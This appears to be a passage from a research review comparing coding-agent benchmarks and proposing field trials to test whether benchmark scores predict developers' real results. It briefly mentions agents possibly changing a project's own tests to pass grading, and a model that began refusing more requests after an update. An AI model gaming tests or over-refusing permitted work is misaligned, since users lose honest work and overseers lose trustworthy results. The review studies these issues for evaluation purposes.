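The selection also makes the scores hard to interpret. Every Harvest task comes from a session where one prompt led to a merged change containing the assistant's code, so an agent had already done at least part of the job. Yet the best model solved only 58.2% of the tasks. Developers may have finished some of the original changes by hand. The pipeline also doesn't restore the developer's uncommitted edits, which the original agent could see, and some tests may reject valid alternative solutions.

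Other flaws could raise scores. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for viewing local changes might show the agent the removed fix. So 58.2% could be too high or too low, even for this narrow group of requests.

### Rebuilding the goal from whole sessions

Long sessions can still be used to build benchmarks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SessionFarmer, which looks for a finished piece of work and gathers every conversation that contributed to it.

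SessionFarmer first groups commits that share a session and that developers made within a day of each other. Because the recording tool links a commit to every session open at the time, including unrelated side questions, a language model then compares each session with the code changes. It keeps a session only if it concludes in three separate readings that the session contributed to those changes. Two more readings must then produce the same first and last commits for the piece of work.

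An agent reads all the relevant conversations and writes a task statement listing the requirements still in force at the end. Each requirement must cite the messages that support it. The developers had changed no test files in 58% of the public tasks, so another agent writes new tests. These must pass on the developer's final code, fail on the original code, and catch deliberately broken versions, each violating one requirement. Finally, an agent that has seen neither the tests nor the answer attempts the task, and the test writer revises any test that seems to have judged the attempt wrongly.

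This process started with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and produced CropChat, a public benchmark with 242 tasks in 61 repositories and 14 programming languages. A second benchmark, CropEnterprise, has 56 tasks from one company's private repository.

In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first, and in 14% the work spanned several sessions. To test how much these later messages mattered, Lu, Zeng and colleagues had the agent write statements from only part of the record. For work that spanned several sessions, statements written from the first message alone covered 26% of the requirements on average, compared with 54% from the first session and 75% from the full record. Because Harvest is restricted to single prompts, it excludes most work of this kind.

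Four engineers who had written the original code checked 28 of the CropEnterprise tasks, with two engineers reviewing each. They accepted the boundaries of the work in 94.6% of reviews and the choice of sessions in 96.4%. In the 52 reviews that reached the task statement, they accepted it every time and called it an exact match 84.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the statements describe what the developers ended up wanting. But the reviews covered only one company's repository, and the developers behind CropChat's public sessions did no similar review.

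### What a complete statement gains and loses

A complete task statement makes grading fairer, because the tests should check only what the agent was told. It also makes runs easy to repeat, because the benchmark doesn't need a simulated user, who might leave something out.

But a complete statement removes the conversation in which the requirements came out. In the booking example, SessionFarmer would state from the start that `next_slot` should return `None` on a full day and skip public holidays, even if the developer had added those rules one at a time. The tested agent wouldn't have to ask about the rules or rework its code to add them. It would also have the benefit of hindsight, since the developer may have thought of the `None` rule only after seeing a wrong attempt.

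The statement also specifies some design choices. If the developer approved a suggestion from the original agent, that suggestion can become a requirement, and a new agent has to follow it even if it has a better idea. CropChat's statements average 374 words, nearly twice as long as the average SWE-bench issue, even though they come from casual conversations.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. The best combination, Kimi K3 in Codex, solved 39.3% of CropChat tasks in a single attempt, and the weakest solved 21.1%. Kimi K3's score dropped to 30.9% in another harness, where it ran out of time about twice as often. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about a percentage point between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only model tried on both benchmarks, solved about 26% of the public tasks and between 16% and 21% of the company's tasks.

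Faulty tests may account for some of these failures. Lu, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge whether agents' patches were correct on 30 CropChat tasks whose tests had needed revision. Even after revision, the tests rejected 34% of the GPT-5.6 Terra patches it judged correct, down from 68%, and 49% of GPT-5.5's, down from 81%. The revised tests also accepted 24% of Terra's incorrect patches and 30% of GPT-5.5's.

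GPT-6 Astra graded about 57% of GPT-5.6 Terra's patches for these tasks as correct, while 48% passed the tests. The 30 tasks aren't typical, because their original tests were bad enough to need changes, and GPT-6 Astra can make mistakes. Still, 39.3% probably doesn't measure precisely how often the best agent does what the developer wanted.

### Tasks from experts and from licensed code

Experts can write new tasks instead of taking them from records of past work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by engineers from Toptal, a company that connects businesses with freelancers. Each engineer chose a codebase they knew and wrote a short request and a solution to it. They could not use bugs that already had a public fix, so there was no published solution to copy. The median request has 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

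Graders give partial credit for each requirement met. Missing an essential requirement caps the score, and breaking certain basic rules, for example by changing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Before accepting a task, the builders confirmed that the author's solution scored 100% and the unchanged code scored zero. For 35 tasks, they also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution.

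Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be chance, while the weakest of the seven models scored 32.2%. These scores include partial credit, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues also picked the final tasks because they were hard for leading models, so the scores don't measure success rates on ordinary work. They reran attempts that reached the step or length limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, although a developer would have had to pay for the original attempts.

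ExpertCrowd-SWE is deliberately closed-world. Its rules require difficulty to come from reasoning, "never from withheld information". Some requests are for changes their author once wished for, so the changes may be plausible without anyone having needed them.

Benchmarks built on private code licensed from companies include real business needs. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks based on such code. (It is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' RealSWE.) In one, the agent must repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own rate, some use an outside tax provider, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are also exempt. The agent works with test versions of the tax provider and the company's ledger, so the task includes outside services that most benchmarks lack.

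Specific Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved 38.8% of Real-SWE, the most of eight combinations of model and harness, and that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved the fewest, at 16.2%. Each combination ran eight times per task, but repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from having only ten tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, rerunning the agents moved scores by less than two points either way, while the choice of tasks added a margin of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points. With ten tasks instead of 100, that margin would be about three times as wide, or 10 to 17 points. Real-SWE is also less open-ended than its business setting suggests. Specific Labs calls the prompts "slightly underspecified", but any behaviour the tests require must be in the prompt or reasonably easy to discover.

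### Short requests and flexible graders

Fixed tests can reject good solutions to a short request. Two companies have tried to solve this by making the grader more flexible.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks based on past changes to 12 open-source projects. Its instructions read like messages to a colleague. Snorkel AI compares a 639-character example with a 6,008-character one from SWE-bench Pro, though it chose both examples and they describe different tasks. For new features, a language model follows an expert's recipe to write tests that fit each agent's solution. The builders run this process three times on the reference solution and three times on unchanged code, and reject the task if any verdict is wrong. This guards against gross errors, but the model could still adapt a test so much that the test misses a real fault in an unusual solution.

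Two language models, including the one that writes the tests, then compare the code with an expert's and judge its quality. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the tests in 61.8% of runs, but it passed them and met all the quality standards in only 39.3% of runs. More than a third of the solutions that passed the tests missed at least one quality standard. Claude Opus 5 passed the tests slightly more often, at 62.1%, but met all the standards in only 34.7% of runs.

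SessionFarmer also uses a language model to judge quality. That judge rejected 2.1% of the solutions that passed the tests on CropChat and 12.6% on CropEnterprise, while METR's maintainers rejected a large share of passing patches even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The models and tasks differ, and some of the maintainers' objections were to bugs rather than style. But differences this large suggest that a quality-based score depends heavily on how strict the judge is, so benchmark builders need to check their judges against people who maintain the code. Snorkel AI says it calibrated its thresholds against human reviewers.

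Cognition's FrontierCode grades more aspects of an agent's work. According to Lu, Pan and colleagues, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grader runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the problem. It can also limit which files the agent changes and how much it changes them. If a good solution uses a different function name from the one in the test, a language model adjusts the test to match.

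One task requires a program to print every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was correct, so ordinary tests of it would have missed the problem. The solution scored zero because the maintainer had made consistent use of the function an essential requirement. If someone later redirected warnings to a file, most of that message would still go to the screen.

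Cognition's claims about accuracy are hard to check. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer grading errors overall, including correct solutions rejected. Cognition also keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

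Making a benchmark harder can widen the gap between models. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the criteria are stricter. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the model SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Claude's lead therefore grew from 4.6 to 21.6 percentage points.

### What each design gives up

Realistic tasks are harder to grade reliably, because short or changing requests leave more room for disagreement about what counts as correct. Flexible graders reduce this problem, but the results then depend on a language model's judgement, which may change when the benchmark's builders update the model. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find mistakes, but AI companies may end up training on them. Keeping the tasks private reduces that risk, but readers must then trust the builder, who often sells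 coding agents or related services.

| Benchmark | What comes from real work | Can others repeat it? | Open to inspection | Main doubt about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Exact prompts and company code | No, and tasks expire | Method only | Often one deciding test |
| CropChat | Goals from recorded sessions | Yes | Yes | Tests reject some correct work |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Existing codebases | In part | 24 of 100 tasks | Tasks chosen for difficulty |
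| Real-SWE | Company code and business needs | No, the code is private | Examples | Only ten tasks |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Past changes to open-source projects | In part | 50 of 100 tasks | Language models adapt tests and judge quality |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers' requests and standards | Only through Cognition | Examples | Outsiders can't check the grading |

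## What field study would test a benchmark's predictions?

Even a benchmark made from a company's own coding sessions may not predict well how its developers will do with a new agent. To test its predictions, researchers would have to write down what the scores predict, assign agents to real tasks at random, and compare the predictions with the results. Published studies have done parts of this, but apparently none has done all of it for coding agents.

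### Turning a score into a forecast

The study should start with a decision, such as which of two coding agents, A or B, a company should use to help maintain its back-end services for the next six months. The relevant work is every maintenance task its developers would give to an agent in that time, including vague requests and tasks that no automated test can grade. If the researchers left those out, they would mostly be comparing one benchmark with another.

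The decision also determines which prediction to test. Choosing between A and B depends on which is better and roughly by how much, but letting an agent work without a reviewer depends on whether it meets a fixed standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

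The researchers then need a rule for converting benchmark scores into results at work. Suppose A scores 60% on the benchmark and B scores 72%, and that with earlier agents, each two-point lead on the benchmark went with about a one-point lead in the share of changes the company accepted. If the company accepts 50% of A's changes, the forecast for B is 56%. The researchers should record this forecast, and how large an error they would tolerate, before they see any results. Otherwise they could count almost any lead for B as confirming the benchmark's prediction.

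Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares offline scores with results from live experiments for 18 pairs of measures. Some of the correlations changed sign between two phases. On one set of simulated tests, models with higher scores showed users more suggestions, but users dismissed more of them. Across nine candidate models, scores on another benchmark correlated only weakly with how much suggested code users kept.

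Even if 18 independent pairs had no real relationship, at least one would look statistically significant by chance 60% of the time at the usual 5% level. A team that picked its best pair afterwards could therefore conclude that a benchmark was predictive when it was not.

### A simple prediction to beat

Newer models tend to score higher on benchmarks and do better work, so benchmark scores can correlate with results at work even if models' release dates would predict those results just as well. The researchers should make a second set of forecasts from release dates alone and check which set is closer to the results.

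The most informative models are those that benchmark scores and release dates rank differently. Suppose model X came out in January and scores 60%, Y came out in April and scores 75%, and Z came out in July and scores 66%. Both methods put X last, but the benchmark ranks Y above Z, while release dates rank Z above Y. Only the comparison between Y and Z can therefore show which method is better.

With many models, researchers can use a partial correlation, which estimates how closely scores follow results among models of the same age. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.80 with results at work, release dates have a correlation of 0.75 with those results, and scores and dates have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Then:

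partial correlation = (0.80 − 0.75 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = 0.43

The benchmark still adds some predictive value, but much less than one would expect from the figure of 0.80. Researchers would need about 40 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of this size.

### Assigning agents to real tasks

In a live trial, a developer would write a request and commit to giving it to an agent before the software picked agent A or agent B at random. This order stops developers from saving their hardest tasks for the agent they prefer. Each task should count towards the agent that the software picked, even if the developer gives up and finishes the work by hand. Dropping abandoned tasks would favour whichever agent people abandon more often.

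Ideally, developers wouldn't know which agent they had. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of studies that measure how AI affects people's performance. The interviewees said participants can usually tell whether they have AI, so their expectations may influence the results. Comparing two agents makes this easier to avoid, because both can run in the same interface under a neutral name, although experienced users may recognise a model's style. The people who judge the finished code shouldn't know which agent wrote it either.

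Live trials are slow and expensive, so researchers may also consider three other designs.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live randomised trial | Whether one agent causes better results in everyday work | Takes weeks, and a bad agent disrupts real work |
| Shadow runs | How agents' first attempts compare on the same live requests | No user answers or corrects the hidden agent |
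| Observational logs | How people use agents over months | Agents get different users and tasks |
| Fixed-task trial | How much each agent helps people with the same task | The task may not be typical |

In a shadow run, the software copies a live request to a second agent, whose answer never reaches the user. Several agents can attempt the same request, so differences in their results can't come from different tasks. But someone has to judge code the user never sees, and the results are hard to reproduce because, as Jha and colleagues point out, both the models' outputs and the environment vary between runs.

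Logs are easy to collect, but comparing models from them can be misleading because developers choose which model to use. It helps to compare models within the same developer and repository, as Hua did, but the comparison could still be unfair if developers gave one model their harder tasks.

A company may be able to run a live trial without much extra expense. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release new tools in stages anyway. If a company chooses at random which staff get the tool first, the staff still waiting can serve as a comparison group.

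### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model.

People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up by METR's estimate.

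Both groups in the pilot had AI. Having to work without it had led developers to avoid METR's late-2025 trial or hold back tasks from it. Participants in the pilot also couldn't choose an easier task. Because METR counted only active human time, they could leave an agent running without using up their eight hours.

The speed-up is relative to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. It also depends on the level of performance METR chose as the target. Improvements often get harder to find as work goes on. For example, people using the older model might cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first 4.4 hours, and to 28 after eight hours. If people using the newer model reached 28 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would be 1.8 times as fast, but their script would be only two minutes quicker than the other group's at that point.

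One task can't show whether the speed-up would be similar for fixing a bug, adding a feature or working in an unfamiliar codebase. A script's running time is also much easier to measure than most software work. Participants didn't have to find out what a customer wanted, and the result didn't depend on a maintainer's opinion of the code.

The pilot is also a weak test of benchmarks. Fable 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and also did better in the pilot, but it is the newer model, so the release dates would have predicted the same result. METR presents the study as a trial of the method and classes it as an unpolished research note.

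Testing a benchmark this way would require more models and many more tasks, sampled from real work. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. It estimates the cost at about $10,000 per new model, or possibly ten times that for work requiring scarce experts. Having two or three engineers attempt each task would double or triple the cost.

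The proposal compares these times with estimates of how long a person would take without AI, such as 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter. If the true figure were 40 hours, every model's estimated speed-up on that task would be double the true one. The ratio between two models' speed-ups would still be right because both use the same estimate.

### Cursor's live comparisons

Cursor says it regularly compares CursorBench with live results. It finds tasks by tracing committed code back to the request that produced it, and it refreshes the benchmark every few months. It also runs controlled experiments on live traffic. Jain says Cursor tracks several measures of how developers interact with the agent and how good its work is, and looks for changes that appear in all of them. In one experiment, Cursor removed the agent's semantic search, which finds code by meaning, and found that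 it mattered most for requests such as questions about large codebases.

These live results are the basis for Jain's claim that CursorBench matches developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. They also reveal problems that CursorBench misses, such as work that satisfies the grader but seems worse to the developer. In a customer story by Anthropic, Cursor's team says it built CursorBench after public scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. Both accounts are promotional, and neither includes the data outsiders would need to recalculate the comparison.

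An independent check would need each model's live result, its margin of error, and the date when Cursor settled on the tasks and grading rules. If Cursor changed the benchmark after seeing live results, its scores would partly match them because of that change, and only models released afterward could provide a fair test. Jain described CursorBench-3, but the benchmark had reached version 4.0, with 58 listed configurations, by November 2026, according to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), so evidence about the earlier version may not apply to the newer one.

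Those 58 configurations are also much weaker evidence than 58 models would be. As Epoch AI explains, Cursor runs each model at several effort levels, and different settings of the same model probably tend to succeed and fail on similar tasks.

### Choosing what to measure

The company's choice between A and B depends on how much useful work the developers get done, and no single measure captures this.

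Accepted changes are easy to count, but developers often merge their own, so a reviewer who doesn't know which agent wrote the code gives a more independent verdict. Counting accepted changes also doesn't measure the effort behind each one, so the study should record how long people spend writing requests, correcting the agent, and reviewing and repairing its code.

Suppose the company accepts 56 of B's 100 changes and 50 of A's, but B's changes take an average of 25 minutes of human time and A's take 15. Including the time spent on rejected changes, each accepted change requires about 45 minutes with B and 30 with A, so B does better on acceptance rate but worse on human time. Less human time isn't always better, because a careless reviewer works quickly and may let faults through.

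Reversions, in which developers undo a merged change, are strong signs of trouble but very rare. The rate in Hua's study was about 0.3%. At that rate, researchers would need roughly 15,700 merged changes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting that one agent had halved it. Developers also repair a lot of bad code without reverting it.

Counting later defects would catch more of those repairs, but it takes months, and people will find a fault in a busy payment page sooner than one in an annual report. Someone also has to trace each defect to the change that caused it, preferably without knowing which agent made the change.

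User corrections are available much sooner, but a low number may mean that the agent understood the request, that the developer gave up on the agent, or that the developer accepted the code without reading it. Human time per accepted change would be a sensible main outcome for choosing between A and B, with defects after several months as a check on careless reviewing.

### How many tasks and models?

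The size of a trial depends on how small a difference it has to detect. For acceptance rates of 50% and 56%, the standard calculation is:

tasks per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44) / (0.56 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,080

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

This calculation treats every task as independent, but tasks from the same developer tend to have similar results, because they share a codebase and a level of skill. If each developer uses only one agent, the required number rises by this factor:

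1 + (tasks per developer − 1) × correlation between tasks from the same developer

With 20 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The trial then needs about 3,100 tasks per agent, which means 157 developers in each group.

Assigning an agent separately for each task means the study needs far fewer tasks, because a strict or highly skilled developer then affects both agents' results about equally. Under the same assumptions, the number needed falls to about 970 tasks per agent if the gap between A and B is similar for every developer.

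A trial of two agents provides only one comparison, however many tasks it includes. To estimate how well a benchmark ranks agents in general, researchers need many agents. If eight agents show a correlation of 0.6 between their scores and their results at work, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.92, so the benchmark could be excellent or useless. With 30 agents, the interval would narrow to between 0.31 and 0.79, but at 1,080 tasks per agent the trial would need more than 32,000 tasks. Probably only a very large company or the maker of a popular coding agent could collect that many.

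*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) shows that a small comparison can be inconclusive. It compared changes in people's ratings of software agents with changes in scores on seven benchmarks covering different kinds of task. The correlation was 0.66 when the model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and −0.11 when it changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. With at most seven points in each comparison, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.2 to 0.9 and −0.8 to 0.7. These overlap so much that the benchmarks may have been equally informative both times.

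### When people and models change during the study

Developers who learn that an agent is good may start giving it harder work, which can hide an improvement. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 70% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while a new agent succeeds on 80% and 50%. If 80% of the old agent's tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62%. If only 40% of the new agent's tasks are easy, its overall rate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50, which is also 62%, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

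Picking the agent after the developer has committed to a task solves this problem, but developers who don't know which agent they will get can't learn to trust the better one with harder work. The trial therefore misses any benefit from that trust. In a note on task substitution, METR distinguishes between AI's effect on people's old tasks, its effect on their new tasks, and the change in the value of their work. These can differ substantially when people change what they work on.

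A trial could capture that adaptation by giving each developer one agent for several months. METR (2026) considered assigning AI by developer in this way but noted that it makes effects harder to detect, as the increase from 970 to 3,100 tasks shows. Researchers could assign agents by task for the main comparison and by developer in a smaller group to see how habits change.

Skill with AI also changes over time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but possibly much more after six months of learning. A trial could balance the groups by experience and report early and late results separately.

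The models may also change. Another interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the research team could no longer use the earlier version. If this happened to one agent halfway through a trial, its result would average the performance of two different versions. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. The researchers should also run the benchmark on that version, with the same harness and settings that the developers use.

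Finally, developers assigned to different agents may share prompts or edit the same files. If agent A leaves messy code in a module, agent B may fail there the following week. Assigning each team or repository to a single agent reduces this problem but requires more tasks, for the same reason that assigning each developer to a single agent does.

### What would count for or against the benchmark?

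In the example, the benchmark predicted that B would lead A by six points. With 1,080 independent tasks per agent, the measured lead would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points.

| Measured lead for B (points) | 95% interval | Meaning for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 to 10.2 | B is better, and the forecast fits |
| 3 | −1.2 to 7.2 | Inconclusive, since both 0 and 6 are possible |
| 0 | −4.2 to 4.2 | The forecast was too high |

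Even a measured lead of exactly six points would support the ranking more strongly than the size of the gap, because the true lead could be as small as two points. The forecast could also get the gap right but both acceptance rates wrong, for example if the company accepted 30% of A's changes and 36% of B's.

The benchmark would have much stronger support if its forecasts were also accurate for agents released after the researchers set the conversion rule, and closer than forecasts based on release dates. The case for using it for this company's maintenance work would be weaker if a precise trial found no lead for B, if A did better, or if release dates predicted the results just as well. The benchmark might still predict results for other kinds of work.

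A trial at another company could also produce a different result. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses METR's first trial, which found that AI increased task time by 19%. If AI's average effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in task time to a 193% increase. Comparisons between two agents may vary less than comparisons between AI and no AI, but researchers would have to repeat the trial at several companies to find out.
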